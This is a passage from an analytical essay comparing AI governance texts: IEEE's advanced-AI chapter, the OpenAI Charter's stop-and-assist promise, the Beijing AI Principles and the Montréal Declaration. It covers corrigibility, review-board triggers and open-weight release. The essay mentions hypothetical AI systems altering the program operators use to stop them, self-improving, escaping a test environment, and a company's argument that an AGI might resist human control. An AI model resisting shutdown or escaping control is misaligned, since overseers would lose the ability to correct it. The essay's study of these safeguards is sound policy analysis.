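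Vlad doubted that companies would follow this kind of advice. In a comment that seems to be about the safe-by-design recommendation, he said it was sound in theory but companies often neglected it even in existing automated systems. He blamed engineers less than he blamed managers who were short of time and money, and the customers and competitors who pressured them. He wanted laws that made companies bear the costs of accidents. The committee's advice contains no such incentive, so a team whose managers refused to pay for safer methods could do little with it.

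In a comment on another chapter, Vlad also pointed out that some automated systems, including those that help fly aircraft, can cause an accident if they stop, so they need a reduced mode in which they keep operating safely. If people came to depend on an advanced AI system, shutting it down could be unsafe even if it complied.

### Review boards and their triggers

The committee's third issue was that AI researchers would face increasingly complex ethical and safety questions. Researchers would have to judge whether a system might harm them, its users or the public, and perhaps whether AI systems, or the simulations they produce, matter morally for their own sake. The committee added that researchers are prone to biases that make them too optimistic about their own work.

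The committee therefore recommended review boards for organisations that aimed to create very capable and autonomous systems. Such boards already oversee research in medicine and the social sciences. The committee said they would give researchers more confidence that their work was appropriate and protect institutions from lawsuits and damage to their reputations. It named Google DeepMind and Lucid AI as organisations that already had boards.

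The members should be impartial experts from a range of fields, who would stay in contact with a project from its beginning. Ideally, they would follow standards developed by the whole field, perhaps through the Partnership on AI. The board and the team should also agree in advance which events would trigger a special review. The committee suggested three:

- The system dramatically outperforms expectations. A team might have predicted that its system would solve 30 of 100 test problems, only for it to solve 90. The result could be good news, but it would show that the team had misjudged what it was building, and perhaps designed its safety tests for a much weaker system.
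- The system rapidly improves itself.
- The system fails to be corrigible, for example by altering the program its operators use to stop it.

Setting the triggers in advance is probably the chapter's most practical idea. A team that has just had a spectacular result has a strong incentive to continue and to explain the result as harmless. If it has already agreed that such a result requires a review, it does not have to decide while excited or rushed. To use the trigger for unexpected performance, the team must also write down what it expects, since nobody can otherwise show that a system has exceeded expectations.

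The trigger for self-improvement depends on what a system does, so it would also cover unintended self-improvement, which Asilomar principle 22, read literally, leaves out. But the principle's safeguards apply before any self-improvement begins, whereas a trigger that waits for rapid self-improvement might activate too late, particularly if Bartosch and colleagues were right that people would soon be unable to follow the system's changes. The two provisions work better together, with strict measures for systems that developers intend to improve themselves and an alarm for the rest. The committee did not include self-replication among its three events, but these were only examples.

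The committee left important details to each organisation. It did not define "rapid" or "dramatically", so a team could set its thresholds too high for any system to reach. It also did not say whether a board could stop a project or only advise. If a board could only advise, a company could continue work on a system that had resisted shutdown, even after the board recommended ending it.

A company that sets up its own board also chooses the members. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, wrote in response to the second draft that trusting self-regulation had never been wise, and cited failures in banking, car manufacturing and tobacco. He wanted IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. In the first draft, another committee had proposed an independent, internationally coordinated body to check whether products met ethical criteria after companies had deployed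 them. The committee on advanced AI wanted reviews to begin much earlier, when a dangerous system might still be an experiment.

The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) collects comments from participants at workshops held in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo that year to discuss the first draft. Some participants worried about the speed of AI. One from industry warned that annual audits could not keep up with it. That supports the committee's proposal for a board that stays in contact with a project. A scholar in the humanities or social sciences suggested standardising the process of undergoing ethical review instead of the content of ethical rules, which is roughly what the board recommendation would do.

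Review boards also had supporters outside IEEE. Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) noted calls for boards to cover AI research, including work on AGI and superintelligence. It describes a design based mainly on institutional biosafety committees, which oversee laboratory work with hazardous biological material. The level of review would depend on a project's risk. A board could use this approach to decide how closely to watch a project from the beginning, and the IEEE committee's triggers to notice when its first assessment had been wrong.

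Company ethics boards have had mixed results. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which played a key role in releasing the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leadership. It also lists failures, including Google's external advisory council, which met significant resistance. These cases show that companies can give a board real influence over a release or a policy, but not what a board would do if a valuable system started to improve itself and the company wanted to continue.

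The committee asked researchers to look for designs that would produce good results even if the developers were not good people, so that safety would not depend entirely on the character of those in charge. This conflicts with its advice on corrigibility, because a system that produced good outcomes under bad operators would sometimes have to resist them, whereas a fully corrigible system would let them modify it for a harmful purpose. The committee did not explain how to reconcile the two. A board with real authority over the operators could reduce the conflict, because the system could then accept correction without everything depending on one team's judgement.

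### Openness and the scale of the impact

The committee's fourth issue was that future AI systems might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. It mentioned unprecedented prosperity before danger, but thought a good outcome would require a concerted effort by AI researchers. It expected capable AI to change global politics as well as the economy. The committee did not estimate how likely such a change was or when it might happen.

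The committee's recommendations here were mainly about sharing information. Academic AI researchers had a tradition of publishing openly, and the committee feared that this would weaken as more of the work moved into companies. It wanted researchers to discuss safety problems and share good practices freely across institutions, industries and national borders. It was more cautious about other research, because a group that built very capable AI would have technology of great economic and perhaps political importance. It wanted such a group to weigh the risks of publishing its results against the benefits.

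The distinction makes sense because a method for preventing accidents helps everyone, including a developer's rivals, while a method for making systems more powerful might also help careless developers. But some work does both. For example, a tool for finding out why a system makes mistakes could help researchers make it safer and more capable. The committee did not say how to classify such work, and companies would have a commercial reason to keep it secret.

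The committee also recommended that institutions encourage researchers to tell the wider AI community, without fear of retribution, if their own laboratory was not following the best safety practices. Outsiders could then learn of problems that an internal board had missed or ignored. This might not work equally well everywhere. One scholar at the Japanese workshops, discussing the teaching of engineering ethics, said that it was impossible to encourage American-style whistleblowing in Japan. Even in a more favourable culture, a researcher might be fired or sued, and the committee could only ask employers not to retaliate. The committee ended by urging developers of superintelligence to adopt Bostrom's common good principle.

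### The second draft

According to its description of the project, IEEE received more than two hundred pages of feedback on the first draft. It published the second draft in December 2017. The new version of the chapter defined its main terms and referred to the Asilomar principles.

A more important addition was the warning that some AGI designs may be impossible to align. In the first draft, the committee had said that some systems would be much harder to align than others, which suggests that a team with an unsuitable design could still succeed with enough time and money. If a design cannot be aligned at all, the only safe response is to abandon it. The warning therefore strengthens the case for choosing a method carefully at the start. It also makes the lack of a test more serious, because a team might spend years on a design without knowing that it could not be aligned.

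### Objections to the chapter

Some participants in the Japanese workshops thought that the chapter weakened the rest of the report. One from the media found it odd that AGI came fourth among eight topics and suggested moving it to the end. Others, from computer science and the public sector, said that once the term appeared, the discussion seemed to be about the future and the report became less useful to companies using AI now. A participant from industry thought that a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI would help companies that wanted to adopt machine learning immediately but felt held back, because they would know which warnings did not apply to them.

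The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee also recorded the opposite complaint, from a computer scientist who found the chapter too focused on the near future and wanted more about AGI as something closer to a human being. Others defended the chapter because the public worried about malicious users and about AI running out of control after a mistaken instruction. Some claimed that runaway AI had already caused real harm, mentioning the Greek crisis and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, but gave no details. Failures of financial software would in any case be evidence about the automation of the time, not about AGI.

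A company called Artificial General Intelligence Inc. was harsher in January 2017. It said IEEE's "umbrella thinking" produced only "hype and fear" and might slow important research. The company argued that nobody had shown AGI was close, and that no publicly known AGI system could endanger anyone in the foreseeable future. It accepted ethical oversight for products such as driverless cars, which clearly put lives at risk, but wanted fewer limits on pure research.

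The committee did not claim that AGI was close. It wrote about what future systems might do and recommended review boards only for projects aiming to create very capable and autonomous AI. But the company was partly right about the breadth of the advice, because the committee addressed its five goals to "all AI research teams", including many whose systems would never need to be confined.

The proposed exemption for pure research is harder to defend. On timing, the committee mainly argued that early choices of method may determine whether anyone can make a system safe later. If so, rules that apply only to the finished product come too late. The company did not answer this argument, though it could have replied that researchers cannot know which early choices will matter, so restrictions might slow useful work without preventing any harm.

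The company also argued that IEEE's approach would create the danger it was meant to prevent. It said that a true AGI would have to form its own goals, might object to being a "slave" of humanity and could find a way out of human control. It thought such a system should have the rights of a person and obey the same laws as other people. This argument is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the concern was only hype, because it implies that an AGI could overpower people if they treated it wrongly. It also assumes that any AGI would resent control, while research on corrigibility aims to find designs that would not. Even if that research succeeds, the question of rights remains. The committee had raised the possible moral importance of AI systems, but it did not discuss whether it would be right to build a being that matters morally and always accepts shutdown.

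### The missing chapter of 2019

The finished edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, does not contain the chapter. IEEE said in the acknowledgements that it could not include the work of three committees "for timing reasons". The other two omitted chapters were about autonomous weapons and extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented environments. IEEE thanked Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, who led the committee on advanced AI, and said the committee's work was continuing.

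The explanation gives no cause for the delay and no sign that IEEE had rejected the chapter's content. The finished edition, which omits the chapter, has eight general principles on subjects such as human rights, transparency and competence. One requires creators to guard against all potential misuses and risks of systems in operation. This is broad enough to cover a superintelligent system, but it includes none of the chapter's advice on corrigibility, safe design or review triggers.

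IEEE said that once the three chapters had passed review, it could add them to *Ethically Aligned Design* or publish them elsewhere. It is unclear whether the chapter on advanced AI completed that review or appeared in final form.

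## The OpenAI Charter and the Beijing AI Principles

OpenAI was trying to build AGI when it published its Charter in April 2018, so the Charter is mainly about OpenAI's own conduct. The Beijing AI Principles, published thirteen months later by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, address everyone who develops, uses or governs AI. Both documents mention AGI and include a provision against an AI race.

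### What OpenAI committed itself to

OpenAI requires AGI to be highly autonomous, which rules out an assistant that needs a person to direct every step. It also requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the word "most" is ambiguous. Suppose a system outperformed people in 60 of 100 occupations of equal size, but the other 40 produced two-thirds of the economy's value. The system would meet this condition if OpenAI counted jobs, but not if it counted value.

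OpenAI made four commitments:

- Broadly distributed benefits: to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".
- Long-term safety: to do the research needed to make AGI safe, encourage other developers to adopt it, and stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first.
- Technical leadership: to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thought that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.
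- Cooperative orientation: to work with other institutions on AGI's global challenges. OpenAI expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, but to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards.

The commitments to leadership and safety conflict to some extent. A company that insists on staying at the cutting edge pressures its rivals to hurry, and OpenAI feared that this would leave too little time for safety work. Its answer was that it did not have to win, because it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from a group that included lawyers and former OpenAI employees, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

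### The promise to stop and assist

The OpenAI Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

If a careful rival had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 20 per cent chance, OpenAI would have to stop competing. If the chances were 60 and 55 per cent, the rival would still meet the trigger, but nobody could be confident that it would finish first. A close race, in which developers are most tempted to cut safety work, would produce figures like the second pair. OpenAI would also need to know how much progress the rival had made, which most companies try to keep secret.

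OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival qualified for its promise to stop competing and start assisting. By default its own leaders would decide, and they would have strong financial reasons to conclude that no rival qualified. They would also have to work out what the promise requires. Stopping competition might mean ending a training run, withdrawing a product or closing a research programme, and assistance might mean providing staff, computers or money. The rival would also have to agree to the terms, and it might not want the help.

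The term "value-aligned" gives OpenAI still more discretion. Because it describes a project, it probably refers to the aims of the people in charge, but OpenAI did not say whose values they must share. A government laboratory might test its systems carefully and intend AGI to benefit everyone, yet insist on keeping control of it. OpenAI could decide either way on whether that laboratory was value-aligned without contradicting the Charter.

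Some restriction of this kind was necessary, because a promise to help whoever was ahead could have obliged OpenAI to assist a reckless developer. But under the restriction, OpenAI may continue to race against a careless rival, which is more dangerous than racing against a careful one. Each laboratory might also believe that it was the careful one and that the others should stop.

The Asilomar participants addressed the same problem by asking all development teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Any developer can endorse that norm and wait for others to act first. OpenAI specified who must act, under what condition and how, so a critic could accuse it of breaking its word if it failed to act. But the Charter requires nothing of other laboratories, and OpenAI is free to compete as hard as it likes until the condition is met.

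### The Charter's status in late 2026

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited these agreements, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that gave OpenAI good incentives.

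When OpenAI planned another restructuring, Not For Private Gain complained in April 2025 that the company had not said whether its new for-profit corporation would honour the promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who regulate charities, then made adoption of the Charter one of their conditions for not objecting. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called this an important concession, but said the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it was not. The attorneys general could therefore object if the corporation abandoned the Charter, but it is much less clear that they could make the corporation help a rival.

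In April 2026 Altman published five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the Charter's promise to give up the race and help a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve a pause, but OpenAI would not have to give up its own attempt to build AGI.

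Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes further than the evidence, because Altman neither mentioned nor repealed the Charter. The original text was still on OpenAI's website in late June, and in September a newsletter, Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, noted that the Charter's definition of AGI still stood. The Charter therefore seems to remain in force, although OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five newer principles in its June public policy agenda. Altman committed to being transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain why the promise was missing.

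OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the promise publicly, though at least one critic has argued that it should. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay that describes Anthropic, a rival developer, as the kind of project OpenAI had in mind, citing Anthropic's safety-focused culture and training methods. To meet the promise's condition, Anthropic would also have to be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI.

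In September 2026, at the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman was asked about AGI and said he personally thought "we're there". Tech Trenches objected that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition, and that they left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. If Brockman is right, no rival can now reach AGI before OpenAI, so the promise has expired. The two years before the launch would then have been the period OpenAI's trigger was meant for. If he is wrong, the promise still applies, but OpenAI is unlikely to look for a rival to assist while its president believes it has already reached AGI.

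OpenAI's non-profit foundation might be able to overrule the company's leaders, because it has approval rights over safety and security decisions. But it is not very independent of them. According to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

By late 2026 Altman favoured other ways of handling competition. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that he wanted all leading laboratories to deliberately slow down, but not stop, so that safety techniques stayed ahead of capabilities. He also warned against letting one laboratory gain too much power. In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman argued that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and OpenAI proposed shared safety standards. On this view, stepping aside for the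 leader could make matters worse. The 2018 promise rested on the opposite judgement, that one careful project helped by its rivals would be safer than several rushed ones. This change of view may explain why Altman left the promise out of his list.

### The Beijing principles on AGI and races

The fifteen Beijing principles fall into three groups: research and development, use, and governance. The provisions on AGI and races are both in the governance group. Under the heading "Long-term Planning", the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. It also asks for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

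The academy did not define any of the three kinds of AI. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that supports human thinking, so the principle seems to cover tools already in use as well as systems that may never exist. The word "always" makes the goal very ambitious, but the academy asks people only to encourage research and consider designs, so a ministry could probably comply by funding an annual workshop. The academy does not say who should pay for the research, or when planning should lead to limits on what developers may build.

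Another governance principle, "Adaptation and Moderation", makes early limits less likely. It calls for governance measures that match AI's stage of development, partly so that they do not hinder its proper use. Under this approach, stricter rules could come too late if capabilities rose suddenly. The two principles are compatible if governments prepare stricter rules in advance and introduce them when systems reach an agreed level, but the academy did not propose this.

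Under "Harmony and Cooperation", the academy calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race", but does not explain what would make a race malicious. The word fits an arms race, whose participants prepare to harm each other, better than it fits two companies that skip safety tests because each fears losing customers. Read literally, the principle might not cover the kind of race that worried OpenAI.

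In *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, a talk at a January 2019 conference on beneficial AGI, Tse (2019) presented the Charter's sentence about a competitive race with his own Chinese translation and argued for international cooperation. The Beijing principles came out four months later, but the timing alone does not show that their drafters used his talk or the Charter. The academy differed from OpenAI on openness. It encouraged open AI platforms to prevent monopolies and share the benefits of AI, whereas OpenAI expected to publish less as the risks grew.

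The academy's page dates the release to 25 May 2019, while TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) gives 28 May. TechNode said the document looked bland but advanced the international discussion of AI. The text was linked to government through the state's backing for the academy and through Yi Zeng, its lead drafter. New America's *Translation* lists him as a member of the expert committee that wrote the separate national governance principles.

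### Yi Zeng and harmonious AI

In December 2018 Zeng and colleagues compared 27 sets of AI principles and observed that most did not cover AGI or superintelligence. They recommended "long-term strategic design" for both. They also wanted drafters to move from human-centred design to "harmonious" design, which would consider people and future AI together as "cognitive living systems". A research centre of China's science ministry supported the study.

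Both recommendations reappeared in the Beijing principles five months later. The planning principle calls for "strategic designs", and the principle on races calls for coping with AI's effects through a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Given the similar wording, Zeng very likely influenced both, although the academy does not attribute individual principles to anyone.

One of the 27 sets was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (2018), which Zeng had led the work on. It touched on eight of the survey's ten topics but went into little detail. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) listed harmonious AI as a separate school of thought alongside human-centred, trustworthy and friendly AI. Another set of Zeng's slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, traced the idea to Confucian harmony in about 500 BCE, presented AI as a potential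 partner, and compared AGI and superintelligence to the virtuous people of Confucian, Taoist and Buddhist thought. The later *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) extended the idea to new forms of life that match or exceed human intelligence, and expressed concern about what might happen if they emerged while people still could not live in harmony with other species.

IEEE's committee wanted AI systems to accept correction from their operators, whereas Zeng hoped that very capable systems would become good partners. Harmony gives developers a goal but no way to tell a virtuous system from one that behaves well only while people are watching. The Beijing principles do not rely on harmony, however. They also take a human-centred approach, requiring AI to serve humanity and conform to human values and calling for continuous work to make systems reliable and controllable.

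Like OpenAI, Zeng was working towards AGI. *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, credits him with leading work on a brain-inspired architecture for it. He also continued to argue for cooperation between countries. Zeng (2021) pointed to an international organisation that helped brain researchers share data and resources, and thought a lasting mechanism for cooperation on AI was even more essential. The Beijing principles had called for cooperation without proposing such a mechanism.

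### What each text requires

If a careful laboratory announced that it would probably build AGI within eighteen months, OpenAI would have to stop competing and offer help, or explain why the laboratory did not qualify. Baidu, which TechNode lists among the endorsers of the Beijing principles, could continue its AGI research without slowing down, as long as it supported work on the risks and did not take part in a malicious race.

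The two texts are closer on what should happen before any such announcement. The Beijing academy calls for immediate research on future risks, and OpenAI separately committed itself to safety research from the start. But the Beijing planning principle also covers superintelligence, which the Charter does not mention. OpenAI's promise concerns who builds AGI first, and leaves open whether the winning project and those who join to assist it should go on to build something more capable.

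## The Montreal Declaration's prudence principle

The Montréal Declaration calls for caution about AI in general and does not name AGI or any other future technology. Its eighth principle requires everyone involved in AI development to anticipate, as far as possible, the harmful consequences of using AI systems and to take appropriate measures to avoid them. The English text calls this principle both "caution" and "prudence".

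### The case for general caution

A general duty of care goes out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular kind of machine. If the next serious danger came from a narrow program for designing molecules, a duty to anticipate harm would apply to it, but a rule about superintelligence would not. The Université de Montréal thought major innovations in AI were arriving ever faster, so it presented the declaration as an open document to be revised as knowledge and techniques changed. A general duty also doesn't require supporters to agree on whether AGI is possible, which helped in a project with hundreds of participants.

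The Montreal Declaration's preamble also warns that the first danger of AI development is the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. The warning is aimed at governing society by algorithm, but the same doubt applies to Asilomar principle 21, under which people plan for a risk in proportion to its probability times its harm. Someone who trusts neither estimate may prefer to ask for care and leave the judgement to whoever faces the decision.

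The disadvantage is that people mostly anticipate harms they already know. A developer who had never heard that a system might resist being switched off could list fraud, spam and biased results, guard against all three, and honestly claim to have been cautious. IEEE's committee listed less familiar failures for developers to look for, but the Montréal Declaration leaves developers to think of them on their own, and its words "as far as possible" excuse those who can't.

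### The five clauses

Clause 8.1 concerns dual use, which means the same work can both help and harm. A program that clones voices can give speech back to someone who has lost it, or help a fraudster impersonate a relative. The Montreal Declaration calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses of both public and private research, but does not describe any.

Under clause 8.2, it is prudent to restrict public access to a system's algorithm when misuse of the system is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

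Clause 8.3, on testing, is the most demanding of the five. Before a system goes on the market, even free of charge, it must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity. The tests must not endanger people's lives or damage their reputations, and the developer must open them to public authorities and others with a stake in the outcome. The clause is stronger on this point than Asilomar principle 22, which calls for strict safety measures but doesn't specify who would check them. But it requires no tests for a system that a company keeps for its own use, so a laboratory could run a very capable system on its own computers for years before the clause applied. IEEE's committee, by contrast, wanted a review board involved from the beginning of a project.

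Clause 8.4 requires developers to prevent the misuse of users' data and keep personal data confidential. Clause 8.5 asks public institutions and businesses to share the flaws they discover, publicly and worldwide, in sectors where AI could seriously endanger people or the organisation of society. Airlines benefit when investigators publish the cause of a crash, but publishing a security flaw before it is repaired also informs attackers.

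Two clauses under another principle, democratic participation, may matter more for very capable systems. Clause 5.4 requires people who discover unexpected effects to report them to the authorities. Developers who discovered that their system had unexpectedly begun to improve itself would have to report it. Clause 5.7 requires that people be able to verify at all times that AI systems do what their developers programmed them to do. Read literally, this would forbid running any system too complex for people to check, although nothing suggests the drafters had such a system in mind.

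### What the drafters left out, and why

The declaration contains nothing on superintelligence, self-improving systems, human extinction or an AI race. The risks in its preamble include lost jobs, restricted choices, political influence, inequality and damage to the environment. One clause reserves the decision to kill for human beings, but it does not address competition to build weapons.

The drafters knew that others had covered these subjects. One drafter, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had taken part in the Asilomar conference. For Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Report Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence 2018* (2018), the team also reviewed seven other documents, including the Asilomar principles and IEEE's second draft. They extracted 230 recommendations and sorted them under the seven values of the declaration's preliminary version: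 well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. No heading was devoted to catastrophic or long-term risk, although the reviewers listed "long-term issues" among the main themes at Asilomar.

They also remarked that the seven documents concentrated on adapting to new technology cautiously and gradually, and were far from the "existential considerations" of writers such as Bostrom and the historian Yuval Harari. That describes most of the seven well enough, but not the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risk by name, or the IEEE draft, whose committee on advanced AI relied on Bostrom.

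Elsewhere, *Montréal Declaration Responsible AI* noted that most people still associated AI with menacing, conscious machines that plan to destroy humanity, and traced this "fantasy" to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It contrasted these machines with everyday AI, such as recommendation algorithms and shopping chatbots, and described intelligent machines as tools for well-defined tasks. That description was fair for the AI systems of 2018, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out superintelligence, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or hostile.

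The Montreal Declaration warns that AI in the wrong hands could become a "weapon of mass domination" through control of private life, concentrated wealth and new forms of discrimination. It also notes that nuclear research did not begin as a project to build bombs, and concludes that people must watch the direction of AI research as well as its uses.

The public workshops probably contributed to the omission. Caution was not among the preliminary version's seven values, and the drafters added it after participants repeatedly raised questions of trust, which the report connects with the reliability of AI systems. The participants discussed scenarios set in 2025. In one, a man secretly changes the settings of his wife's self-driving car to protect her at other people's expense, and the car severely injures a cyclist. In another, a judge must decide whether to follow an algorithm's advice to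 send a hacker to prison. Each of the 45 discussion tables then chose two or three issues to address before 2025. Responsibility was a priority at 29 tables, autonomy at 26 and privacy at 25. Participants who worried about superintelligence in 2060 had little opportunity to say so. The results are therefore weak evidence that the public thought such risks unimportant.

### "Use" and "a high probability of occurrence"

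The main sentence of principle 8 concerns the harmful consequences of AI "use". A bank that relies on a faulty credit program is using it, and so is a criminal who writes fraudulent messages with a chatbot. It is less clear whether a developer uses a system by training it. A strict reader could say that nobody had yet used a system that escaped from its test environment and damaged other computers. However, clause 8.1 covers research and development, which supports a broader reading of the principle. That reading also better fits the drafters' comments on nuclear research.

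Clause 8.2 is narrower because it covers only misuse. It would not apply to a system that caused a disaster through its own error while its owner used it as intended. The misuse must also have "a high probability of occurrence", which gives a very different result from judging risks by their expected impact.

Suppose a laboratory could publish two programs. A biology program has a 1 per cent chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. A hacking program has a 90 per cent chance of helping criminals attack hospitals and kill 1,000 patients, an expected toll of 900 deaths. Under Asilomar principle 21, the biology program deserves about 111 times as much mitigation effort. Under clause 8.2, only the hacking program meets the condition for restricting publication, because misuse must be highly probable and a 1 per cent chance is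 not.

The difference grows if many laboratories publish such programs. If a hundred of them each release a biology program with the same 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 63 per cent, even though no single release meets the condition in clause 8.2.

The best reply is that clause 8.2 governs only publication. The principle's main sentence has no probability threshold, so the laboratory would still have to anticipate the pandemic and take appropriate measures, which could include keeping the program secret. Under clause 8.2, restriction is prudent when misuse is likely, but this doesn't imply that it is imprudent otherwise. The biology program would also have to meet the strict requirements of clause 8.3 before release.

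This reply shows that the declaration does not tell developers to ignore unlikely disasters, but it gives them less help in deciding what to do. A program could be reliable and secure, and so pass the tests under clause 8.3, while doing exactly what a murderer asked of it. If the main sentence already required secrecy at a probability of 1 per cent, it is hard to see why the drafters mentioned a high probability. They may have wanted to stop laboratories from using remote dangers as an excuse for secrecy. That aim is reasonable, and the concern behind it resembles Patrick Lin's worry that an enormous imagined harm can dominate any calculation.

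The French text, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), differs slightly from the English in attaching the high probability to the serious danger rather than to the misuse. Suppose people will almost certainly try to misuse a program, but there is only a 2 per cent chance that any of them causes an epidemic. An English reader could conclude that the condition is met because dangerous misuse is very likely, while a French reader would probably conclude that it is not because the epidemic itself is unlikely. The French text uses the same threshold in clause 5.5, on the code of algorithms that public authorities use to make decisions. The English version of that clause has "high risk", which a reader could take to mean probability and harm together.

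These details would matter if governments based new rules and laws on the principles, as Bengio said he wanted in The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration*. A regulator would then have to decide what probability counts as "high", and over what period.

### Openness against prudence

Clause 5.10 states that AI research should remain open and accessible to all. For a laboratory with a dangerous result, this clause supports publication, while clause 8.2 supports restriction. The Declaration does not rank its principles, but its general rule is that each principle's scope limits the others, so clause 8.2 presumably creates an exception to openness. On that reading, research stays open unless the exception applies, which it does not for the imaginary biology program.

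Clause 5.10 covers research and clause 8.2 covers a system's algorithm, so the two do not always conflict. A laboratory could publish a paper on its findings and withhold the program. But if the paper explains the method well enough for others to rebuild the program, withholding it achieves little.

The conflict between the two clauses is the starting point for Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. They thought that most people who disagree about publication differ less in their basic values than in what they believe about three matters:

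- Risks: publishing may help malicious people, but secrecy may concentrate power in a few rich laboratories and countries.
- Efficacy: restriction may be pointless if another group will soon release the same thing, or useful if a delay gives people time to build defences.
- Future needs: if far more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to practise careful publication now, even on systems that do not need it.

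Montréal's general caution is connected to the dispute about superintelligence because two researchers could agree that a program is harmless and still disagree about withholding it, if only one of them expects much more powerful systems within a few years. The declaration does not help them resolve this, since its drafters took no position on what future AI might do.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that a laboratory can publish only part of its work, and can choose when and to whom to release it. It might describe the biology program in general terms, give the working version only to vetted medical researchers, and wait a year before publishing more. They noted that few laboratories published fully working systems anyway, often for practical or commercial reasons.

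They wanted established procedures for these decisions, so that laboratories could not use the danger of misuse as a pretext for keeping advances to themselves. Biology has specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has bodies that manage the disclosure of dangerous information. They also raised the option of assessing risks before research begins, when a laboratory can still choose a different project. They acknowledged that this is difficult in AI, where much research produces general abilities with many possible uses.

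### GPT-2 and the later dispute over open models

OpenAI tested public opinion on this question in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text-generating language model. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, citing concerns about malicious uses. Some researchers welcomed the decision and the discussion it started, while others were very critical. Zachary Lipton, whom Whittlestone and Ovadya cite, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a dishonest way to attract publicity.

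OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the following months and the full model in November 2019, when it reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. This does not settle the argument, because the model may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The critics' argument that withholding the model was futile had gained some support in August, when two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model.

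GPT-2 would probably not have met the condition in clause 8.2. Someone was very likely to misuse it for spam or fake news, but this was unlikely to endanger public health or safety. In that case, clause 5.10 would have favoured immediate publication. OpenAI instead followed its Charter, which is more guarded about publication. Staged release was partly practice for later models, so its value depends on the beliefs about future needs that Whittlestone and Ovadya identified.

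By 2025 the dispute was mainly about open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who can download them can run the model on their own computers. Supporters argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, let outsiders study the models and keep a few companies from controlling them. Opponents reply that users can train away a model's safeguards, and that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The US government encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The following month OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that this version stayed below its threshold for high capability.

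Such a test measures how much harm a model could do if misused, whereas clause 8.2 also depends on how likely misuse is. That likelihood is harder to estimate for open weights because copies remain available indefinitely, and a small chance of serious misuse in any one year becomes a larger chance over twenty. The argument continued in 2026 with much more capable models. The probability threshold in clause 8.2 would be hardest to defend for a model whose release cannot be reversed.

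### Criticism from the other side

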